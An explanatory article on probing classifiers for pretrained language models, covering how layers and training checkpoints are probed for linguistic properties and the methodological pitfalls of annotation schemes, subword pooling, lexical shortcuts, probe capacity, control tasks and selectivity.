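# Probing pretrained language models layer by layer and checkpoint by checkpoint

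## Layers, checkpoints and probing classifiers

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from a language model's internal vectors. The language model is a neural network already trained on a large body of text without grammatical labels, usually to predict missing or upcoming words. If a simple probe can recover such labels from the vectors, the vectors hold information about grammar in an accessible form. Researchers probe each layer of the network to find where this information becomes readable. They also probe checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training, to find when it becomes readable.

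Probing is older than the language models it is now used to study. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to 2015 studies of static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, and then to work on translation systems and sentence encoders. The literature has since grown large. López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models*, searched for articles on the subject from 2018 to October 2024. They got about 5,580 hits and selected 160 works for analysis.

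### From tokens to layers

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. These vectors are called input embeddings and make up layer 0, where "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. Each later layer computes a new vector for every token, partly from the vectors of other tokens, so the two uses of "bank" can have different vectors. A vector that depends on the surrounding text is called a contextual representation.

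*Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which builds its layer 0 from characters. A convolutional network passes small filters over a word's spelling to produce a vector, so even a word absent from the training text gets one. Above this are two layers of LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which process a sentence one token at a time and carry a running memory. Each layer has a forward LSTM that runs left to right and a backward LSTM that runs right to left. The model is trained to predict the next token from the top forward vector at each token, and the previous token from the top backward vector. ELMo joins the forward and backward vectors of each LSTM layer end to end, so each token has three vectors, one each for layers 0, 1 and 2.

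BERT is a transformer, a network whose layers use self-attention to compute each token's new vector from the vectors of all tokens in the sequence, with weights that depend on the text. A feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) released a base model with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors, and a large model with 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors. Each token's input vector is the sum of three embeddings, for the token itself, its position, and which of two text segments it belongs to, so it does not yet contain information about the neighbouring words.

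Ordinary next-word prediction is useless for training a model that attends in both directions, because the other tokens would give the model information about the word it has to predict. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained BERT to restore hidden words. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, replaced 80% of those with a mask marker and 10% with a random token, left the last 10% unchanged, and had the model predict the original token in every case. They also trained BERT to predict whether the second segment of its input followed the first in the source text.

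Most later models are decoders, transformers in which a token can attend only to itself and the text on its left. Meta's Llama models are decoders, and so are the models in Pythia, a suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for research on training. The Pythia models have 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 6 to 36 layers. A probe on a decoder's vector for a word can't use the words that follow it. In "the old man the boats", "man" is a verb, but the decoder's vector for "man" reflects only "the old man".

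Work on decoders often describes the layers in terms of a residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) set out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A transformer layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it. With x(ℓ) for the vector that enters a layer, a(ℓ) for the output of that layer's attention block and m(ℓ) for the output of its feed-forward block, the update is

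x(ℓ + 1) = x(ℓ) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ).

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual design, in which attention adds its output to the vector, and the feed-forward block then works on the result and adds its own. Pythia instead computes both outputs from the same input. In either design, the vector at any depth equals the input embedding plus everything the blocks have added so far (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). This holds only loosely for BERT, which rescales the vector after each addition. A probe at layer 8 therefore has access to the sum of all contributions up to that point, so its score does not measure what layer 8 itself contributed.

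### One probing run

Suppose the model is BERT-base, the property is part of speech, and the labelled data come from OntoNotes 5.0, a corpus annotated for syntax, names and coreference. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) uses a version of this corpus with about 116,000 sentences for training, 16,000 for tuning and 12,000 for testing, and 48 possible tags.

The researcher first freezes BERT's weights. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) explain in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* that an unfrozen model could rearrange its representations to suit the probing task, and the probe would then measure the rearrangement. Next the researcher runs every sentence through the frozen model and stores the vector that one layer, say layer 5, produces for each token. A linear probe multiplies the vector's 768 numbers by a table of weights with one row for each of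 the 48 tags. This gives each tag a score, and the probe predicts the tag with the highest one. Training adjusts the table's 36,864 weights to fit the labels of the training sentences. The researcher then judges the probe by its score on test sentences that were not used in training.

The researcher then trains a new probe for layer 6 and for each remaining layer, which gives thirteen scores for layers 0 to 12. To study checkpoints, the researcher repeats this on each saved copy of the model. Pythia has 154 checkpoints per model, so probing every layer of its largest model, including layer 0, would take 5,698 probes for a single task.

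The comparison should include layer 0 because many labels can be predicted from the word alone. In the edge-probing experiments of Tenney and colleagues, a probe restricted to BERT-base's input embeddings reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 88.4 on part-of-speech labeling. A probe with a learned mixture of all layers reached 96.7, and context accounts for the difference of about eight points.

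Belinkov writes the model as f, its representation of a text x at layer l as f_l(x), and the probe as g, which maps f_l(x) to a label z. The probe's score depends on f, g, and the datasets used to train each. A comparison of layers should vary only l, and a comparison of checkpoints should vary only how much training f has had. "The vector at layer l" also needs a definition, because several vectors share the same layer number. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024), for example, applies linear probes to the running total in the residual stream and also to the separate outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

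### What the probes predict

Six properties recur throughout the literature. The definitions and most of the examples here follow Tenney and colleagues.

| Property | What the probe must predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | The word class of a single token | "brand" in "a global brand" is a noun |
| Constituents | The type of phrase that a group of words forms | "is a global brand" is a verb phrase |
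| Dependencies | The grammatical relation of a word to its head, the word it depends on | In "Atmosphere is always fun", "Atmosphere" is the subject of "fun" |
| Entity type | The kind of thing that a name refers to | "Disney" is an organization |
| Semantic roles | The part that a phrase plays in the event a verb describes | In "Mary pushed John", Mary does the pushing and John undergoes it |
| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Obama" and "the former president" |

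Papers can use the same name for different tasks. For dependencies, Tenney and colleagues give the probe a word and its head and ask for the relation. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (Liu, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) uses that task and adds a second, in which the probe must decide whether two words are head and dependent at all. The negative examples pair the dependent with a random other word from the sentence.

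Two suites supply many of the tasks. *SentEval* (2018) began as a toolkit for testing sentence vectors on applications such as sentence similarity and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Probing papers that name it usually mean ten later tasks, distributed with the toolkit, which Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) designed in *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*. Each task asks for one label per sentence from one vector per sentence, with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 each for validation and testing:

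- The surface tasks ask for the sentence's length, in six bins, and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains.
- The syntactic tasks ask whether two adjacent words have changed places, how deep the parse tree is, and which sequence of phrases stands at its top.
- The semantic tasks ask for the tense of the main verb, the number of its subject and the number of its object. Two more ask whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original one, and whether two coordinate clauses have changed places.

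Conneau and colleagues took some steps to limit the shortcuts a classifier could use. They sampled sentences so that tree depth does not simply track sentence length, and in the tense task, no verb form that carries the answer appears in both the training and test data. Several tasks take their labels from an automatic parser, which introduces errors. When one of the researchers checked 200 test sentences per task by hand, 84% of the tree-depth labels were correct. The researchers also concede that the line between syntactic and semantic tasks is somewhat arbitrary.

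Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing, which works below the level of the sentence. It treats each annotation as a labelled edge that attaches to one span of text, as for an entity type, or links two, as for a semantic role or a coreference link. The probe receives only the vectors inside those spans. It projects them to 256 dimensions, pools each span into a single vector by a learned weighted average, and passes the result through a small two-layer network that scores every possible label. When the probe links "it" to "Disney", any information it uses from the rest of the sentence must already be in the vectors of those two words. A single sentence vector does not support this inference, because pooling over the whole sentence obscures which words carried the information. The suite covers the six properties in the table plus two more semantic tasks, and scores them all by F1. Because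 the probe receives the correct spans, its scores are not comparable with those of a full parser or coreference system, which has to find them.

### Steps, tokens and epochs

Researchers measure progress through pretraining in steps, tokens or epochs. A step is one update of the model's weights, computed from one batch of text. The token count is the amount of text processed so far. A pretraining epoch is one full pass through the corpus, so its length depends on the size of the corpus.

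Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model for 143,000 steps. Each step used a batch of 1,024 sequences with 2,048 tokens each, or 2,097,152 tokens, so the full run covered about 300 billion tokens. They trained one set of models on the Pile, a public text collection of 334 billion tokens by their count, so the run ended before completing one epoch. They trained a second set on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates, which had only 207 billion tokens, so the same number of steps came to about one and a half epochs. They saved one checkpoint at initialization, ten at powers of two from step 1 to step 512, and one every thousand steps after that.

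The number of epochs in BERT's pretraining is harder to determine. Devlin and colleagues report a million steps at 128,000 tokens per batch, or approximately 40 epochs over a corpus of 3.3 billion words. But they also report that sequences were 128 tokens long, instead of 512, for the first 90% of the steps. If the batch stayed at 256 sequences throughout, the run covered about 43 billion tokens, which is closer to 13 epochs than to 40. Steps or tokens are therefore safer than epochs for comparing checkpoints from different models.

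A probe epoch is one pass through the labelled data, and it updates only the probe. With the 116,000 OntoNotes sentences and batches of 32, it takes 3,625 steps. Tenney and colleagues do not fix the number of epochs; on most tasks, they test the probe every 1,000 steps and stop after 20 tests without improvement. Conneau and colleagues plot probing accuracy against the sentence encoder's training epochs, so each point on the curve comes from a probe trained on a different state of the encoder. "Accuracy after five epochs" can therefore describe a fully trained probe on a language model that has had five epochs of training, or a probe trained for five epochs on a finished language model. In fine-tuning, an epoch is a pass through task data that updates the language model itself; Devlin and colleagues recommend two to four.

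### Readable and used

Researchers can probe different layers of one checkpoint to find where information becomes readable, or the same layer at different checkpoints to find when. Both methods measure what a particular probe can recover. Liu and colleagues point out that a low score may mean that the vector lacks the information or that the probe is too weak to extract it. When they used ELMo's vectors to detect grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29.4 and a probe with one hidden layer scored 47.5 on the same frozen model.

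A high score does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. As Belinkov stresses, the model and the probe are trained separately, and the model's own predictions play no part in the experiment once the vectors are stored. Word identity, for example, enters the residual stream at layer 0 and can persist there, so any property that follows from word identity may remain readable many layers up, even if no later computation uses it. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to alter the vectors and measure the effect on its predictions. The early experiments of this kind that Belinkov reviews disagree with one another.

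## Choosing the labelled task and the vectors to probe

Before training a probe, a researcher has to choose the labelled data and the vectors to give the probe. These choices can change which layer scores best, even for the same language model. For example, a claim that semantic roles are most readable at layer 6 holds only for the annotation scheme and sentences used to test it.

### Annotation schemes

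Linguists often have several schemes for labelling the same property. In "Mary bought a book", the PropBank label for "Mary" is Arg0, a numbered role that usually marks the most agent-like participant. The VerbNet label is Agent, one of about 30 roles shared across many verb classes. The FrameNet label is Buyer, a role specific to one frame, which describes a type of situation such as a purchase.

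Kuznetsov and Gurevych (2020), in *A Matter of Framing*, tested whether the annotation scheme affects which of multilingual BERT's 12 layers a probe relies on. They used 11,300 English sentences annotated under PropBank (5 labels), VerbNet (23 labels) and FrameNet (189 labels), so only the labels differed between experiments. The sentences contain 23,900 labelled arguments (participants in the event a verb describes).

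Their probe took one vector for the verb and one for the argument, and mapped the pair to a role. Each vector was a weighted sum of all layers, with its own learned weights that summed to one. The average layer number under these weights, called the center of gravity, indicates the depth the probe relied on. Kuznetsov and Gurevych repeated the experiment on a German corpus with 5,500 arguments.

| Vector | PropBank | VerbNet | FrameNet |
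|---|---|---|---|
| Verb, English | 5.47 | 4.28 | 4.36 |
| Argument, English | 6.11 | 6.05 | 6.16 |
| Verb, German | 5.18 | 5.24 | 5.13 |
| Argument, German | 6.12 | 6.06 | 5.75 |

In English, replacing PropBank labels with VerbNet labels moved the verb's center of gravity by 1.19 layers and barely moved the argument's. That is a large shift for this model, whose centers for recognizing a word (4.80) and for natural language inference (6.28) were only 1.48 layers apart. It also moved the verb side of role labelling from after part of speech (5.29) to before it. The shift was hard to see from accuracy, since the English probes scored between 0.92 and 0.96 under all three schemes.

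VerbNet and FrameNet roles depend on the class or frame of the verb, so Kuznetsov and Gurevych infer that the probe for these roles used lower layers to get information about the verb's sense. English PropBank roles depend less on the particular verb, and the PropBank probe used much the same layers as a dependency probe.

The schemes are almost the same for German verbs. German PropBank annotators started from FrameNet data and kept the numbered roles consistent within each frame, so the labels reflect verb groupings that English PropBank leaves out. The same scheme name can therefore refer to different tasks in two languages.

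Dependency probes require a similar choice between annotation schemes. For "sat on the chair", Universal Dependencies (UD) links "sat" to "chair" and treats "on" as a dependent of "chair". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) links "sat" to "on", and "on" to "chair". Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, probed BERT and ELMo models of 13 languages for both kinds of tree. UD trees were generally easier to recover, but the advantage varied in size across languages and layers.

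### One vector for a word

When BERT's tokenizer splits a word into pieces, a probe that predicts one label per word must use either one piece's vector or a combination of several. Kuznetsov and Gurevych used the first piece's vector, while edge probing uses a learned weighted average of the pieces' vectors.

Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, compared nine ways to get one vector for a word from its pieces. They tested nine languages with multilingual BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, both multilingual models with 12 layers. The choice matters little for words that stay whole, and multilingual BERT's tokenizer split only 14% of the English words in their data, but 67% of the Finnish ones. At layer 6 of multilingual BERT, a probe for the case of Finnish nouns was 33.0% accurate with the first piece and 90.7% with the last. Finnish marks case with suffixes, so the evidence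 is usually at the end of the word. For Arabic noun case, the first piece did slightly better, with 76.5% against 73.3%. For named entities, the two differed little beyond the first few layers.

The accuracy gap between first and last pieces was widest in the lower layers, where probes of the last piece were up to eight times as accurate on Finnish noun case. Self-attention can carry information from the ending to the first piece, but this takes several layers. A researcher who probes first pieces may therefore conclude that case becomes readable only in later layers, although it was readable from the last piece much earlier.

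Averaging the pieces does not solve the problem, because it can give lower accuracy than using the last piece alone. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that probes using the last piece (or byte) had an average accuracy of 82.57% for mT5, a multilingual model, and 82.86% for ByT5, a related model whose tokens are single bytes. Probes using the average of all pieces had average accuracies of 75.28% for mT5 and 76.40% for ByT5.

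Ács and colleagues also trained a small attention network to weight the pieces. This worked best for morphology, and the network gave the last piece the highest weight for more than 80% of words. Adding the network raised the number of trained parameters from about 40,000 to 77,000, so part of the gain may come from the larger probe.

### One vector for a sentence

BERT places a special marker at the start of every input, and many researchers use the marker's vector to represent the whole sentence. Others average the vectors of all tokens. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, compared the two on BERT-base with five SentEval tasks.

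The choice of vector had a large effect on the layer at which swaps of adjacent words became detectable. The average vector reached an accuracy of 0.84 at layer 3, while the start marker reached only 0.65 there and took until layer 8 to reach 0.84. In detecting swapped clauses, the average did better through layer 6, and the marker did better from layer 8 onward, by up to four points.

Mohebbi and colleagues then asked which tokens were behind the results for the average vector. For token i, they computed

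score(i) = (∂y / ∂h_avg) · h(i),

where y is the probability that the probe gives the correct label, h_avg is the average vector and h(i) is the token's own vector. The gradient ∂y / ∂h_avg is the direction in which a small change to the average raises y fastest. A token scores high if its vector points strongly in that direction.

| Task | Tokens that contributed most |
|---|---|
| Swapped words | The swapped words themselves |
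| Swapped clauses | "and" or "but" between the clauses |
| Tense of the main verb | Verb endings such as "-ed" and "-s" |
| Number of the object | "a", "an" and the ending "-s" |
| Sentence length | In higher layers, the full stop and the separator that ends the input |

To check that these patterns did not depend on one trained probe, Mohebbi and colleagues retrained the probes on 10% of the data. The average correlation between the new token scores and the old ones ranged from 0.60 to 0.84, depending on the task.

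These results help explain why the start marker lagged on swapped words. The evidence is concentrated in two tokens, and the marker reflects it only after attention has carried it there. So a late peak for the marker may show when the information arrives there, not when the model first computes it. Instead of reading only the marker, a probe can learn its own attention over token positions, which matters for later tests of the order of tasks.

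### Labels that follow from the word

If a researcher splits the corpus into training and test sentences at random, the two sets will share most of their frequent words. Because many labels follow from the word alone, the probe can then score well by memorizing one label per word.

Even an untrained network makes this possible, because it still gives each word piece a consistent random vector. Kuznetsov and Gurevych identified English words with 92% accuracy from an untrained copy of multilingual BERT. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (2023) attributes much of the similarity between pretrained and random encoders on edge-probing tests to biases in the test data. With the biased examples removed, simple probes showed a significant difference between the two kinds of encoder.

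Labelling errors can create further shortcuts. Mohebbi and colleagues found that many singular names ending in "s", such as "Zeus" and "Lois", are labelled as plural in SentEval's subject number data. A probe could match those labels by checking the last letter. The researchers left the task out of their analysis.

One remedy is a lexical split, which divides word types instead of sentences. If "committee" is in the test set, none of its labelled occurrences are used in training. For tasks that involve two words, the researcher must also decide whether one or both have to be new. The split prevents the probe from memorizing test words, but it does not remove lexical information from the vectors. The layer-0 vector of an unseen noun may still be close to those of familiar nouns, so the researcher still needs to compare results with layer 0. Conditional probing, covered in a later section,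 builds that comparison into the score. Control tasks, covered in the next section, measure memorization directly.

In *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) warn that a probe may take another shortcut by learning from information about neighbouring words instead of grammatical structure. In their follow-up, *Test Harder than You Train* (2021), they trained probes on easy examples and tested them on hard ones, using every layer of BERT-base.

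In one experiment, an example counted as easy if the word had its most frequent tag. If "increase" is usually a noun in the training data, the probe trains on its noun uses, and its verb uses appear only in the test. Accuracy was 23 to 42 points lower than on an ordinary test, depending on the layer. Accuracy was very low in the first layers and much higher in later ones, as one would expect if the probe needs context to override the usual tag.

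In another experiment, hard examples were those that probes had been slow to learn. With this definition, accuracy kept falling toward the higher layers, whereas syntactic probes usually peak in the middle layers. The two definitions of a hard example led to opposite trends across the same layers.

### Testing syntax with pseudowords

A syntactic probe can also rely on word meaning. For example, "coffee" is often the object of "drank", so a probe might link the two words without using the structure of the sentence. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, removed many such cues by replacing words in test sentences with pseudowords, strings that look like English but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced, so the correct parse tree did not change.

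They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Both predict how many steps separate two words in the parse tree. The perceptron probe is trained to recover the tree and is scored by the percentage of correct links. The structural probe is trained to predict the distances and is scored by the correlation between predicted and true distances.

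On pseudoword sentences, the perceptron probe's score fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points across the three models, but BERT still beat a baseline built from static word vectors and position embeddings by 20.4 points. With the structural probe, the leads were much smaller. BERT's lead over a baseline that always predicts the most common tree for a given sentence length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's fell from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

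The probes had therefore relied partly on meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because a probe trained only on ordinary sentences may have learned to use cues that the pseudowords remove. Training on pseudoword sentences would be a fairer test, but they had too few pseudowords. Tokenization may add to the drop, since a tokenizer is likely to split unfamiliar strings into several pieces and the probes used only the first. The experiment also does not show whether pseudowords change which layer is best, because the researchers chose layers by their scores on ordinary sentences.

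### Word identity in large models

Lexical information remains a problem in recent models. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and two embedding models, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the input token from its vector.

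Token identity was easy to recover in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network. It became somewhat easier to recover in later layers, then harder again near the end. A property that follows from word identity may also become harder to recover in the middle layers and easier again later. When Rizwan and colleagues probed Gemma for word senses, accuracy fell in the middle layers and then partly rose again. Plotting token identity beside the linguistic property helps a researcher recognize this pattern.

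A second experiment tested whether shared wording outweighs meaning. Each example had an original sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that reused most of the original's words but changed its meaning. For "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building", the distractor replaced "inside" with "outside". A layer passed if the original and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor.

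Failures were most common in the middle layers, where token identity was hardest to decode. Wording can therefore still affect the vectors even when a token-identity probe scores low. Failures also persisted in the upper layers, and even the embedding models performed poorly when a distractor changed only an attribute or a relation.

How the sentence vector was formed also changed these curves. In a decoder, the first token cannot attend to the rest of the sentence, so Rizwan and colleagues used either the last token or the average of all tokens. Averages generally did better in the pretrained and instruction-tuned models, but their scores often dipped in the middle layers, where last-token scores tended to stay flat or rise slowly.

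### Distance between words

A dataset with many examples that need information from distant words may favour higher layers. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, measured this distance as context length, which runs from the start of the first labelled span to the end of the last. They computed the expected layer of seven tasks in BERT-base, which is the average layer number weighted by how much the score improves when the probe gains access to each layer. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included examples with longer contexts.

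Context length can even reverse the order of two tasks. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities within every range of context lengths, but they have a higher one if all the dependency examples span nine or more tokens and all the entity examples span three to five. By varying the lengths in each dataset, Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 of the 5,040 possible rankings of the seven tasks.

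An invented example shows how two datasets for one property can give different best layers. Suppose a probe labels dependencies in image captions and in contracts. Its accuracy depends only on the layer and on whether the two words are near or far apart. In the captions, 90% of the pairs are near. In the contracts, 40% are. If p is the share of near pairs, the accuracy at layer ℓ is

S(ℓ) = p · s_near(ℓ) + (1 − p) · s_far(ℓ).

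| Layer | Near pairs | Distant pairs | Captions | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 60% | **91.5%** | 74.0% |
| 6 | 93% | 70% | 90.7% | 79.2% |
| 8 | 90% | 78% | 88.8% | **82.8%** |

Layer 4 is best for the captions and layer 8 for the contracts, although the model and the probe treat each kind of pair identically in both. Of the three layers, layer 4 is best when more than about 83% of the pairs are near, layer 8 when fewer than about 73% are, and layer 6 in between. Weighting both datasets to the same share of near pairs would give them the same best layer, but that layer would still depend on the share chosen. Plotting separate curves for near and distant pairs avoids this problem. Slobodkin and colleagues likewise recommend plotting the expected layer for each range of context lengths when comparing several tasks.

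The distances between words in the probe's training data also matter. Kunz and Kuhlmann trained a dependency probe only on adjacent words and tested it on words at least five positions apart. Its accuracy did not exceed 46% in any layer. Adding pairs two positions apart to the training data raised the maximum to 62%, while a probe trained on all distances peaked at 85% on the same distant pairs.

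## Training and scoring a probe so that layers can be compared

With the labels and vectors fixed, the simplest way to compare layers is to train one probe on each and rank the layers by accuracy. On an easy task, the ranking can depend on chance. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo several times, changing only the random seed. Layer 1 beat layer 2 by 97.48% to 97.31% with seed 1, but lost by 97.38% to 97.48% with seed 0.

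A difference in accuracy between layers can mislead even if it persists across random seeds, because accuracy depends on the probe as well as the vectors. For example, a large probe can memorize the labels of more words than a small one. Accuracy also doesn't show how much training data the probe needed. A probe may reach the same accuracy on two layers but need 1,000 examples for one and 100,000 for the other.

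### Linear and multilayer probes

A probe's capacity is the range of relationships it can learn. A linear probe computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the token's vector, W and b are learned, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Each number in h raises or lowers a tag's score by an amount that does not depend on the other numbers. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds one or more hidden layers. With one, and leaving out the constant terms, it computes

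softmax(W₂ g(W₁h)),

where g replaces negative numbers with zero. This step lets the probe combine features. It can learn a label that applies only when two features differ, for instance, which a linear probe cannot.

The grammatical-error scores cited earlier come from a wider test by Liu and colleagues, who tried larger probes on ELMo for tasks where linear probes had done badly. In the great-grandparent task, the probe predicts the type of phrase three levels above a word in the parse tree. Each probe's score comes from its best layer.

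| Task | Linear | MLP, 1,024 hidden units | Two-layer bidirectional LSTM, then MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | 82.85 | 87.19 | 90.05 |
| Grammatical errors | 29.37 | 47.45 | 48.34 |
| Great-grandparent phrase | 67.50 | 78.80 | 90.38 |

On a fourth task, finding the words that "and" or "or" joins together, the MLP scored 55.09 and the LSTM model 87.07.

The LSTM reads the vectors of the whole sentence, so it can compute relations between words that no single vector contains. To separate this advantage from the effect of probe size, Liu and colleagues also trained a small LSTM probe with slightly fewer parameters than the MLP. On grammatical errors it did about as well as the MLP (48.90), so they conclude that the linear probe had lacked capacity. On great-grandparents it reached 84.96, six points above the MLP. They infer that ELMo's vectors lacked some of the syntactic information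 and that the LSTM had learned to compute it.

A probe that combines information across tokens is poorly suited to comparing layers. It can add the context that layer 0 lacks and higher layers already contain, which reduces the differences between their scores. Edge probing avoids this by giving the probe access only to the labelled spans.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Even a probe that reads a single vector can memorize words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this with a second task that has the same inputs and the same set of labels but no linguistic content. For part of speech, they give each word type one of 45 tags at random and use that tag in every sentence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. For dependencies, they assign each word type one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence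 or to the last.

A probe can learn a control task only by recognizing each word and memorizing its label. It can do no better than chance on words missing from its training data. Selectivity is accuracy on the linguistic task minus accuracy on the control task, so a probe with high selectivity learns the real labels much better than the arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on ELMo's layer 1:

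| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Part-of-speech accuracy is almost the same in every row, while control accuracy varies by nearly 29 points. The large MLP gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags and 21.6 points on arbitrary ones.

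A rank-10 linear probe reduces the vector to ten numbers and uses them to score the tags. It has 10,690 weights, excluding constant terms, the same number as the MLP with ten hidden units. The only difference is that the MLP replaces negative numbers with zero, yet it scored 16.6 points higher on the control task. Two probes with the same number of parameters can therefore differ in capacity.

Hewitt and Liang also found that the MLP was better at telling adjectives from nouns but often labelled the singular name "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun. They suspect that the MLP combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name, a combination that ELMo itself may not represent.

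The pattern holds in newer models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) trained linear probes and small MLPs on every layer of 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. On average, the linear probes were more selective than the MLPs in early, middle and late layers, even on a task where the MLPs were more accurate.

### Regularization, training data and equal settings

Regularization limits what a probe can learn without changing its architecture. The usual method was dropout, which sets a random share of values to zero at each training step. Hewitt and Liang found that dropout did not reliably make MLPs more selective. With 40% dropout, the part-of-speech MLP's selectivity fell from 4.5 to 4.1. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, worked better for dependencies, raising the MLP's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

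Reducing the training data also limits memorization, because a general rule usually takes fewer examples to learn than a list of words. Hewitt and Liang cut their 39,832 training sentences to 4,000 and then 400. This made part-of-speech probes more selective with little loss of accuracy. It substantially lowered accuracy on dependencies, so the amount of data that suits one task may be too small for another.

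The probe should have the same architecture, training sentences, optimizer, stopping rule and number of seeds at every layer. A researcher who tunes the probe should run the same search at each layer and choose settings on development data.

Equal settings can still have unequal effects. Li and Subramani's linear probe has a closed-form solution,

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the vectors, Y holds the correct labels, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large weights. If one layer's vectors are ten times as large as another's, XᵀX is a hundred times as large, and the same λ has only a hundredth of the effect. Such differences occur in practice. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, where a sharp drop in the vectors' effective number of dimensions coincided with these outliers. Standardizing each dimension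 with its mean and spread in the training data puts the layers on a common scale.

Small differences also require enough test data. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, warn that a gap of around half a point in a pilot study may reflect no real difference. They recommend repeating the pilot on other samples, and they compare probes with McNemar's test, which counts only the examples on which the two disagree:

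χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b),

where a is the number that only the first probe gets right and b the number that only the second gets right. Suppose two layers differ by 0.4 points on 10,000 tokens. If a is 120 and b is 80, χ² is 8, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. If a is 520 and b is 480, the gap in accuracy is the same, but χ² is only 1.6.

### What selectivity says about ELMo's layers

Hewitt and Liang used selectivity to revisit the standard finding that ELMo's layer 1 is better than layer 2 for part of speech. They included an untrained LSTM that ran on ELMo's layer 0. The control accuracies below are calculated from their other two columns.

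| Vectors, linear probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Layer 1 is 0.6 points more accurate than layer 2 but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1 and that the probe uses it to predict the tag. The untrained network supports their explanation, since its accuracy is within 0.3 points of layer 2's but its selectivity is far lower.

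Layer 2's higher selectivity does not establish that it represents part of speech better. Its accuracy on real tags is lower, so its lead in selectivity comes entirely from the six-point drop in control accuracy. A layer can become more selective just by losing information about which word it represents. The reversal also depends on the task and the probe. For dependencies, the linear-style probe that Hewitt and Liang used was slightly more selective on layer 1 (6.7 to 6.2), while the MLP was more selective on layer 2.

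Selectivity is hardest to interpret when the linguistic label follows from the word. Li and Subramani trained probes to identify a word's lexeme, the dictionary entry behind its forms, such as "walk" for "walked". Linear probes reached accuracies between 0.8 and 1.0 on English in early layers, but selectivity stayed near zero throughout. For inflection, such as tense and number, selectivity was between 0.4 and 0.6. Li and Subramani attribute the high lexeme accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a lexeme task is close to a lookup from word forms to labels, so subtracting control accuracy removes much of the information the task was meant to measure.

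*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy can come only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The arbitrary labels are new to the model, but its vectors already contain the word identities needed to look them up.

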